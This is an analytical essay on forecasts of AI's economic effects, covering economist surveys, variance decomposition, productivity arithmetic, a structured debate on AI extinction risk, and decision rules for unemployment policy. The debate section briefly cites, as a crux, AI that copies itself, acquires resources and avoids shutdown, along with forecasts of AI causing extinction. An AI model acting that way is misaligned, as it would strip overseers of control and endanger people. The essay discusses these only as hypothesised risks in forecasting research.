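The economists' rapid forecasts describe a big change by ordinary standards. According to Karger and colleagues, the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, and participation was last below 60% for a whole year in the 1960s. By 2050 the economy would be 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast. But the growth they forecast is still far below the 10 to 15% a year that Amodei has suggested.

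AI accounts for only part of the expected fall in participation, because the population is also ageing. Even in the slow scenario, economists expect participation of 59.2% in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference between that and 55.0% to AI. This difference is 4.2 points, or about 11 million of 270 million adults. They round it to 10 million "lost jobs", though the figure would also include people who could afford to stop working.

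Part of the fall in labor force participation that the economists forecast for 2030 had already happened when the survey closed. The rate fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, more than a third of the 1.6-point drop they expected over five years. AI isn't necessarily the cause, since retirement and immigration also affect the rate.

When economists explained why capable AI would add so little to growth, they most often wrote that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, falling immigration and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

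### Is the disagreement about AI?

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) collected published forecasts of AI's effect on growth and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, forecasters mostly agree about how quickly technologies spread and how well AI can substitute for people, but they expect AI to improve at very different rates.

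Karger and colleagues tested this claim by splitting up the variance of the forecasts. Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean. It divides exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario means

If everyone knew which scenario was coming, the variance between scenario means would disappear. So if that variance is a large share of the total, much of the uncertainty about the economy comes from uncertainty about AI.

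A rough sketch for participation in 2030 shows how this works. The researchers pooled the economists' forecasts, including the range that each economist thought possible, into one distribution. Its 10th percentile is 56.9% and its 90th is 65.2%. For a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 3.2 points and a variance of about 10.5. Take participation to be 59.3% in the rapid scenario, which has a 14% chance, and 61.5% otherwise:

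variance between scenarios = 0.14 × 0.86 × (61.5 − 59.3)² ≈ 0.58

This is about 6% of 10.5. This calculation is rough because the real distribution isn't a bell curve and 61.5% is the forecast for the slow scenario alone. The researchers' own calculation, which fits a distribution to each economist's answers, gives 3.2%.

Even that 3.2% is mostly not disagreement. An economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance is unsure about AI, whether or not anyone disagrees with her. The full analysis therefore also separates the doubt within each person's forecast from the differences between people. For economists, it divides the variance as follows:

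| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's doubt about the economy, given AI progress | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given AI progress | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's doubt about AI progress | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

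Disagreement about economics accounts for roughly fifty times as much of the spread in 2030 growth forecasts as disagreement about AI. The AI experts show the same pattern. In their forecasts of participation in 2050, disagreement about the economy accounts for 62% of the spread and disagreement about AI for less than 1%.

### Why disagreement about AI counts for so little

The economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect even rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. Raising the chance from 6.7% to 20% would raise an economist's expected growth by about 0.13 points.

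If they thought rapid AI would add ten points to growth instead of one, the same disagreement about its probability would produce a hundred times as much variance, because variance depends on the square of the gap. In an invented example from Karger and colleagues, one forecaster gives rapid AI a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Otherwise, both expect about 2% growth. Here the choice of scenario accounts for 89% of the variance, and disagreement about AI outweighs disagreement about economics by 11% to 3%.

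The method could therefore have supported Cunningham, but the answers didn't. For the same reason, the result applies only to people who believe, as these economists do, that very capable AI would have a moderate effect, so it doesn't explain why they disagree with someone who expects 30% growth.

The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios, which favours their conclusion because disagreement about which of the two is more likely then counts as disagreement about economics. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario probabilities ranging from 17% to 60%. But their growth forecasts for the two scenarios, 2.0% and 2.6%, are so close that the merger probably misattributes less than 2% of the total variance. After correcting for this, disagreement about economics would still be by far the largest source of variance.

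### Did respondents imagine machines that outperform people?

The forecasts for the rapid scenario look strangely mild. In that scenario, AI can do the work of any paralegal or clerk as cheaply and reliably as a person by 2030, yet economists expected white-collar workers to still be about a fifth of the labour force in 2050. Their rapid-scenario forecasts of which occupations would grow by 2030 were statistically indistinguishable from their overall forecasts.

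Slow adoption is a good explanation of the forecasts for 2030, since employers would have had almost no time to respond. It is less convincing for 2050, twenty years after such machines would have become available, though electricity took longer than that to change factories.

Respondents may also have stuck too closely to the past. The survey displayed historical data beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues accept that this could have anchored the answers. Someone who started from a chart of US growth since 1980 would probably think a forecast of 4% was bold and 15% was absurd, whatever scenario the question described.

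Some respondents may have imagined weaker machines than the rapid scenario described. The scenario includes both software that thinks and robots that do physical work, and respondents who departed from it mostly assumed faster progress in software and slower in robotics. If two economists pictured different machines, part of their apparent disagreement about economics is a disagreement about AI. The researchers think this effect is small because the written explanations were fairly consistent.

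Many respondents also appear to have taken the scenario seriously. Their growth forecasts rose from the slow scenario to the moderate to the rapid, and their uncertainty grew. In the rapid scenario, the economists' pooled forecasts give about a one in seven chance that labor force participation will be below 45% in 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce. Some respondents wrote about social unrest or the end of most paid work. These answers are not visible in the median forecast of 55%.

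Comparing the main survey with a second one suggests that economists' growth forecasts depend very little on what they think of AI. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group that answers monthly questions about AI, received a shorter version of the questionnaire. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the 10% median in the main survey. Yet the median growth forecast for 2030 with no scenario assumed was 2.5% in both, and the forecast for the rapid scenario was slightly lower in the panel, at 3.0%. Different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison can't show that the same economists changed their minds about AI and kept their growth forecasts.

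A future survey could test this by randomly assigning respondents one of two descriptions. Half would read the current rapid scenario, and half would read one in which AI and robots can do every job in the economy. If both groups forecast growth of 3.5%, they are probably not basing their forecasts on the description. The survey could also ask who does a paralegal's work in 2050, and why an employer would still pay a person to do it.

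### Expecting powerful AI but not explosive growth

Some economists largely share the fast camp's view of AI but reject its growth forecasts. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. They make no claim about 2080, but over the next 10 to 15 years they expect economic growth of perhaps 4 to 5% a year and consider more than 10% extremely unlikely.

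Better test results can't resolve their dispute with Amodei, because they already expect spectacular results. Moll and Imas add that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

The Chicago Fed survey is less fair to Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. It interprets this as growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in a decade would need only about 15% a year. That is still above anything the survey treats as plausible.

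### Rebuilding Acemoglu's estimate

Broad surveys can hide how much economists disagree. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that the Financial Times asked 94 economists about AI in October 2026, and 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly in growth and productivity within ten years. An economist could agree with that whether she expected an extra half a percentage point of growth a year or an extra five.

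It is easier to see what drives an estimate by working through the arithmetic. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who is among the most sceptical economists, uses a simple formula:

productivity gain = share of work AI affects × cost saving on that work

Daron Acemoglu expects AI to affect about 5% of output and raise productivity by 0.71% over ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). This implies a cost saving of about 14% on the affected output (0.71 ÷ 5) and a productivity gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year.

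At the other extreme, Anton Korinek has modelled an economy that grows by 18% a year, about 250 times Acemoglu's yearly figure. AI Frontiers puts the difference at 25-fold because it compares Korinek's yearly rate with Acemoglu's ten-year total. Korinek's figure describes what could happen once AI can do nearly all work, and isn't his prediction for the next decade.

Using the formula doesn't necessarily lead to a sceptical forecast. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it in 2024 and reached an estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's.

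The next table shows how the result changes with the inputs. The first row uses an economist's actual inputs, and the others are illustrative. Multiplying understates the gain when savings are large, because if total costs fall by a quarter, the same money buys a third more. The last column accounts for this.

| Assumption | Share of work affected | Cost saving | Fall in total costs | Growth added per year |
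|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 5% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| AI also learns many hard tasks | 50% | 14% | 7% | 0.7 points |
| AI also halves the cost of those tasks | 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.9 points |
| The same AI, but firms adopt a fifth of it in ten years | 10% | 50% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| The same AI, but firms adopt just over half of it | 28% | 50% | 14% | 1.5 points |
| AI does four fifths of all work almost free | 81% | 100% | 81% | 18 points |

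**Hard tasks.** Acemoglu calls a task easy if it has an objective measure of success and a simple link between actions and results, as in transcribing a recording. Diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers is hard, because success depends on context and may not be apparent for years. He argues that without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate the average person. Korinek replies that difficulty is a matter of degree, and that AI will keep getting better at harder tasks as companies use more computing power and data. In the table, accepting Korinek's reply multiplies Acemoglu's estimate by ten.

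**Institutional friction.** The fourth and fifth rows describe the same AI, yet in one it adds three times as much growth as in the other. The two rows roughly match the forecasts of the OECD and Goldman Sachs. Neither forecast was calculated this way, but AI Frontiers attributes much of the difference between them to institutional friction. The OECD's economists stress licensing, legal liability and regulation, particularly in fields such as health care. Goldman Sachs expects firms to invest in whatever is profitable, and the rules to adapt.

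**Automated research.** Better inputs alone can't plausibly produce growth of 18% a year. The last row requires AI to take over four fifths of all work within ten years at almost no cost. Even then, growth would return to its old rate once AI had finished spreading. Forecasts of explosive growth therefore usually assume that AI also produces new ideas. Population growth limits the number of human researchers, but companies can run more AI researchers by buying more computers.

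This assumption matters because if automated research doubled AI's contribution to growth every year, Acemoglu's 0.07 points would reach 18 points after eight years. For the first few years, the contribution would be too small to see in national statistics. But the doubling might never begin, because good ideas get harder to find and many experiments take a fixed amount of time. AI Frontiers notes that patents per US researcher show no clear upturn and that drug approvals haven't become faster.

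Acemoglu and Korinek therefore differ a great deal about AI itself, as Cunningham says, because they disagree about whether machines can learn hard tasks or do research on their own. The economists in the survey were given a description of what AI can do, and they disagree about what happens given those capabilities. Cunningham's claim holds up reasonably well for the most famous published forecasts, but fails for the survey and for Moll and Imas.

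### Which evidence should change which forecast

If Acemoglu is right, AI should remain most capable where answers are easy to check. The mathematical results of 2026 are consistent with this, since a computer can check a proof. METR's finding that models did worse on judgement than on coding supports his view. An AI system that chose better job candidates than experienced managers, or consistently got better results from pupils than good teachers do, would be strong evidence that the barrier he describes doesn't exist.

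New test results give the economists in the survey little reason to change their growth forecasts. If one of them decided this year that the rapid scenario had a 50% chance instead of 14%, she should raise her growth forecast for 2030 by only about a third of a percentage point. Evidence about adoption would change her forecast more. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether AI spreads faster in regulated fields such as health care, and whether research output starts to rise with computing power instead of the number of researchers.

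It also proposes comparing wages. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses and teachers keep theirs, that would favour Acemoglu's view. But Korinek also expects AI to learn the easy tasks first, so for several years this result would do little to distinguish their views. Falling pay in harder jobs, such as nursing and teaching, would be much more informative.

Knowing how fast AI will improve would not make the economy much easier to forecast. The standard deviation of the economists' pooled growth forecasts for 2030 is 1.49 percentage points. It would fall only to 1.36 if they learned progress would be slow or moderate, and rise to 1.98 if they learned it would be rapid. A finance ministry that became certain of rapid AI progress would therefore have to plan for a wider range of tax revenues than it does now.

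## A structured debate between forecasters: how far to move towards the other side

The economists in the Chicago Fed survey disagreed widely about what very capable AI would do. Ezra Karger, who worked on that survey, had already tested whether people move closer together after hearing each other's reasons, using a more extreme dispute about whether AI will destroy humanity. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had 22 people argue about this for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and their views barely changed.

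### Who argued, and what they concluded

The debate was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists, who had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put that chance above 10%. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the debate, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

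The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but it looks much more persistent when measured in odds. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 208 times at the end.

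The debate doesn't account for all of this movement either. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

### Searching for a question that would settle it

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. For each of the best ones, participants estimated how likely an event was by 2030 and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if that event happened.

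The most promising crux was whether METR, or a group like it, would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%:

| METR's finding by 2030 | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap |
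|---|---|---|---|
| AI has these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No such finding | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Combining their views gives the first outcome a probability of about 22%, so the gap they should expect in 2030 is:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The gap starts at 22.7 points, and one of the best questions anyone could find would narrow it by about one point. On the researchers' measure, which uses logarithms, the reduction is 5%. The narrowing comes entirely from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes slightly less worried.

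Economic data was less useful for resolving the disagreement. Participants considered whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and the median person in each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe on learning the answer. Many saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, or thought 4% unremarkable by historical standards. Even much faster growth would not have settled the matter. The concerned group gave a 43% chance, and the sceptics 2%, that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. But ten of the 22 thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four expected no difference.

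For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would make no change.

### How much of the gap is about timing

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They also came close on whether AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years, at 30% and 40%. They differed much more about when:

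| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up to the totals. The median concerned participant said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

The sceptics explained the long delay much as Narayanan and Kapoor might. They expected a long tail of important tasks to need people, robots to lag behind software, and organisations to hold back from using powerful AI.

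The groups disagree about the severity of disasters as well as their timing, and their forecasts come close only when the question allows both more time and milder disasters. The list of bad outcomes includes a halving of the population and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10, as well as extinction. The groups' median forecasts that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 were 0.02% and 12%. Their medians for AI killing more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 were 1% and 32%.

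### Why the arguments moved people so little

By the end of the debate, each side could list the other's best arguments in roughly the words the other side used, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they still disagreed.

Small expected movements are partly an arithmetic result of an extreme starting point. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of ever reaching 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%.

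The groups also began from different assumptions. The sceptics thought a long series of things would have to go wrong for humans to go extinct. The concerned participants thought a long series of things would have to go right for humans to survive, because humans have driven many less intelligent species extinct. People who start from such different assumptions can hear the same argument and each become slightly more confident in their own view. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with identical priors cannot go on disagreeing once they know each other's probabilities and know that they are all rational. These groups didn't have identical priors, so their disagreement doesn't prove that anyone was irrational.

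The debate produced arguments but very little new evidence. Academics who run experiments with their opponents report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

Some of the forecasts were also unstable. Concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37% for existential catastrophe when they spent about ten minutes imagining two AI disasters with a growing death toll, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a similar question. People who are that unsure how they would react to evidence may not be good at identifying their own cruxes.

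Arguments about jobs seem to have a similar structure. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. On employment, it traced 47.8% of the underlying disagreements to forecasts, 37.8% to beliefs about causes, and only 7.5% to current facts. It also paired every optimistic conclusion about jobs with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and the two contradicted each other in only 37% of pairs. An optimist who says AI will create new jobs and a pessimist who says it will widen inequality may both be right. The guests are not a random sample, and counting disagreements doesn't show which ones matter most. But if the pattern holds more widely, better figures on today's employment would resolve little of the dispute.

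### What an equally good opponent should do to your confidence

In a standard philosophical example of disagreement between equals, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been right equally often before, but today one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. David Christensen argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) that both should become much less confident and take the two answers about equally seriously. The first friend can't use her own sum to show that the other made a mistake, because that sum is what is in dispute. She needs an independent reason to think he got it wrong, such as how much wine he has drunk.

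In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga puts the idea in terms of probability. Before looking at the bill, the first friend should estimate how likely she is to be the one who is right if the two of them disagree. If her estimate is 50%, it should still be 50% after they disagree.

Elga also explains why this rarely requires people to meet halfway in politics or ethics. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions, so each already thinks the other's judgement is poor in that whole area and doesn't regard the other as an equal. The two groups in the AI debate were in much the same position, because they disagreed about which kinds of argument to trust.

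That may excuse their stubbornness, but the excuse is dangerous because anyone could use it to dismiss any opponent with whom they disagree about enough things. Christensen's demand for independent reasons helps guard against this.

Thomas Kelly objects, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), that the original evidence still counts when people disagree about it. Suppose the arguments about AI, properly weighed, support a risk of 1%, and two careless readers arrive at 30% and 50%. If splitting the difference were enough to make them reasonable, they could both reasonably settle on 40%, even though the arguments support 1%. Kelly thinks people should count both the arguments and the fact that a competent person reads them differently. Someone who weighed the arguments correctly should therefore move less than someone who didn't.

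I think Kelly is right about what the ideal belief would be. But his view is hard to apply, because the person who made the mistake usually feels just as sure as the person who didn't. Christensen's and Elga's advice is more useful to an onlooker who can't assess the technical arguments and has little to judge by except the people making them.

### Whether the two groups are equals

The two groups had different expertise. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political questions that resolve within two years, and in one large project the average question was open for 214 days. The concerned participants knew more about AI, and several also had good public records on short-run questions, but nobody has a record of forecasting as far ahead as 2100. An outsider might reasonably trust the concerned participants more on whether AI could develop dangerous goals, and the superforecasters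 more on how governments would respond.

The sceptics put in more than twice as many hours as the other side. They also read a series of essays making the opposing case and questioned AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

The organisers recruited people because they disagreed, so we can infer little about opinion in general from the size of the gap. In the earlier tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Those odds differ by a factor of about eight, compared with 200 in this debate. People who already think AI may kill everyone are also more likely to become safety researchers, so safety researchers' concern is weaker evidence than it would be if they had all entered the field undecided.

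Both sides have something to gain from being believed. The charity Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. Safety researchers have a professional stake in the risk being taken seriously. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary of a survey about when AI would outperform superforecasters had left out important nuance. In the dispute about jobs, the most prominent people predicting rapid change run companies that are worth more if investors expect a transformation. Such interests are a good reason to discount an unsupported opinion, but not a measurement that others can repeat.

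So neither group had a clear advantage on grounds independent of the dispute, though they were not as neatly matched as the two diners. Both groups probably moved too little, especially the participants at the extremes, such as the sceptic who began at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion.

### Two ways to combine 20% and 0.1%

Suppose an outsider trusts both groups equally and wants a single number. The plain average of 20% and 0.1% is about 10%. The main alternative is to convert both probabilities to odds and take the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product:

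pooled odds = √(0.25 × 0.001) ≈ 0.016

That is a probability of about 1.6%, less than a sixth of the plain average. The two methods diverge only when at least one estimate is extreme:

| Two estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% and 50% | 27.5% | 19% |
| 0.1% and 20% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 0.0000001% and 20% | 10% | 0.0016% |

The plain average makes sense if one person has basically the right picture of the world, the other has the wrong one, and you can't tell which is which. Then there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.1%, which averages to about 10%.

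The geometric mean makes sense if both people are reading the same evidence and their errors multiply the odds. If one tends to put the odds ten times too high and the other ten times too low, the geometric mean cancels the errors, while a plain average leaves most of the overestimate in place. If a new finding triples each person's odds, it also triples their geometric mean, so it doesn't matter whether you combine the estimates before or after the news. With a plain average, combining first gives 25% and combining afterwards gives 22%, unless you also revise how much you trust each person.

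Both methods handle very low forecasts badly. The plain average barely changes whether a sceptic says 0.1% or one in a billion. The geometric mean changes so much that a single overconfident person can lower it a thousandfold.

For this debate I would start from the plain average, because the groups held two incompatible views rather than making noisy estimates from a shared one. But the result then depends almost entirely on giving them equal weight. Someone who thinks the concerned group has only a 10% chance of being right gets about 2% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.1%), close to the geometric average. For some decisions these differences don't matter. One participant thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

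Another option is not to combine the numbers. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that most uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance, which a single probability hides. It gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one side and might have one on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. Reporting both numbers shows a minister how much is unknown, but to decide what to do, she will usually need something closer to one number.

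### Whether track records can set the weights

If one group has predicted AI better so far, perhaps it deserves more weight. Some questions from the 2022 tournament have now resolved, so the two groups' accuracy can be compared. Rosenberg and colleagues report that superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, so both forecasts were too late, but the experts' forecast was closer.

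Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, while experts gave 24.6%. If those were two forecasts of a single event, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.5, and someone who began by trusting both groups equally should now put 72% of the weight on the experts. Weighting the risk estimates of 20% and 0.1% this way gives a risk of about 14%.

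It would be a mistake to adopt the concerned group's view just because the tournament's experts did better on questions about AI benchmarks. Those experts were mostly not the people who later joined the concerned group. Results on AI benchmark questions also tend to go the same way, so doing better on several of them is weaker evidence than it seems. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. We don't know whether people who forecast the next few years well also have better views about the distant future, and the Forecasting Research Institute treats this as an open question.

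The institute's monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answered a shorter version of the Chicago Fed questionnaire, should eventually provide a better record. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

An expert in that position should raise her forecast for the next benchmark. But, as with Hinton and the radiologists, it doesn't follow that she should raise her forecast for job losses by nearly as much. She may have underestimated what AI will be able to do and overestimated how quickly employers will use it, and the two errors might cancel out.

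LEAP could test this by separately scoring its members' forecasts of benchmarks, adoption and employment. If the members who best predicted this year's benchmark results also best predicted this year's hiring figures, a good record on capability would be a reason to trust someone's forecasts about the economy. If the two scores were unrelated, the fast camp's success in predicting benchmarks should count for little in an argument about jobs.

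### Moving towards someone in practice

An economist might give the fast view a 5% chance and then learn that a colleague, whose judgement she trusts as much as her own, gives it 50%. Either method of combining their views would raise her estimate to between 19% and 28%. Most people would resist such a large move.

She has a good reason to move less if she already knew that many people like her colleague hold his view, since her 5% should already reflect that. If he has seen a measurement that she hasn't, she should look at it and judge it herself. But if she knows of no such reason, and can't point to anything outside the argument that makes her the more reliable of the two, then staying at 5% means giving her own opinion extra weight just because it is hers.

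## Unemployment and retraining policy: comparing decision rules

The economist who combines her own 5% with her colleague's 50% can leave her estimate between 19% and 28%, but a labour minister who is just as unsure has to write a budget. If she changes nothing, she is relying on change being slow, because unemployment insurance in the United States typically pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. That suits people moving between similar jobs, but it would do much less for people whose whole occupation had shrunk.

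Ministers who agree on every fact may still choose different policies, because they may use different rules for deciding under uncertainty.

### Four scenarios without probabilities

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, describe four scenarios for how AI could change the US economy over 30 years. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios because they think doing so would be exceedingly difficult. The table shows how each scenario differs from official projections, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056.

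| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incomes rise | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 126% |
| Permanent job loss | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126% |

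In the third scenario, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any one time, perhaps call-centre staff first and some kinds of lawyer later. For comparison, competition from Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007.

An AI boom would not necessarily raise enough tax revenue to support the workers it displaced. Government debt ends up above today's level in all four of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios. The fourth has twice as much extra growth as the third but no less debt, because all its gains go to capital. They assume the government would collect only about 15% of that income in tax, whereas the richest fifth pay 25.9% of their income overall. At the higher rate, debt would fall below today's level.

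None of the four scenarios describes a future in which AI changes little, and even the fourth adds only two points to the unemployment rate over three decades, far less than Amodei forecast within five years. A policy that works in all four scenarios could therefore still fail if the forecasts of rapid change are right.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of outcomes over a shorter period, from modest to extreme change by 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment, close to what people who forecast slow change expect.

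### The cost of preparing for the wrong future

Governments can prepare too much. AI Frontiers warns that a country which borrowed against an AI boom that never came could face a debt crisis and high inflation. A country that didn't borrow would still have taxed people to pay for programmes that few of them needed.

Preparing too little mostly hurts people who lose their jobs. Employment eventually recovered in places exposed to Chinese imports, but almost entirely because new people found work there, rather than the workers who were laid off. Another study that Dynan and colleagues cite found that long-serving male workers who lost their jobs were much more likely to die in the following year, and that some of the extra risk lasted at least two decades.

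Waiting lets a government aim its policies at problems it can see. But many effects of Chinese imports were deeply entrenched before politicians discussed them much. Waiting could be even worse in the fourth scenario, where the owners of capital might use their new wealth to block the taxes needed to help everyone else.

Suppose a government has three options. It can wait, or it can prepare fully by creating large permanent programmes of benefits, training and public jobs now. It can also prepare in stages, which means upgrading its benefit offices and starting small programmes that it could expand later. In the slow world AI displaces few people at a time and most find other work. In the fast world unemployment passes 10% within a few years. The table gives illustrative losses, which include both wasted money and harm to people:

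| Option | Loss in the slow world | Loss in the fast world |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare in stages | 10 | 35 |
| Prepare fully | 30 | 10 |

### Choosing by expected loss

The standard rule in economics is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of its losses weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability of the fast world, the expected losses are:

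wait: 100p

prepare in stages: 10(1 − p) + 35p = 10 + 25p

prepare fully: 30(1 − p) + 10p = 30 − 20p

Waiting is best if p is below about 13%, staged preparation is best from there to about 44%, and full preparation is best above that. An economist therefore doesn't need to determine whether p is 19% or 28%, because staged preparation is best at both values.

The economists in the Chicago Fed survey gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance on average. That figure would narrowly favour stages if it were used as p, but p is the chance of mass unemployment, which rapid progress need not cause. Karger and colleagues report that the median economist expected unemployment of 6% in 2030 if AI progressed rapidly, and 5% with no scenario assumed. Someone who thinks mass unemployment would follow in only a quarter of the rapid cases should set p at 3.5%, and under the rule she should then wait.

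The answer depends just as much on the size of the losses. If the loss from waiting in the fast world were 400 instead of 100, acting in stages would be better than waiting whenever the probability of that world was above about 3%. Two ministers can agree on the forecast and still disagree about policy because one thinks a year of mass unemployment does four times as much damage as the other thinks it does.

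Elmendorf compares preparation to insurance. "It might happen, and you'd rather not be surprised when it does," he told Harvard Gazette. At a 10% chance of the fast world, waiting has an expected loss of 10 and acting in stages has one of 12.5. The extra 2.5 is like a premium that reduces the worst loss from 100 to 35. It may be worth paying if the losses are in dollars, because losing another dollar hurts people more when they have already lost most of their income. If the figure of 100 already includes that suffering, using it to justify the premium would count it twice.

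### Choosing without probabilities

A minister who trusts no probability could choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst-case losses are 100 for waiting, 35 for stages and 30 for full preparation, so the minister would choose full preparation. Compared with stages, this reduces the worst-case loss by 5 but adds a loss of 20 in the slow world. The rule is very cautious, because it would lead to the same choice even if the fast world had a one in a million chance.

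An option's regret in a given world is its loss minus the lowest loss the government could have achieved in that world. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret across all the worlds is smallest.

| Option | Regret in the slow world | Regret in the fast world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Prepare in stages | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Prepare fully | 30 | 0 | 30 |

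The minimax regret rule narrowly favours preparing in stages. Small programmes help little if unemployment rises faster than the government can expand them. If that raised the loss from stages in the fast world above 40, the rule would switch to full preparation. At a loss of 60, for example, the largest regret from stages would be 50.

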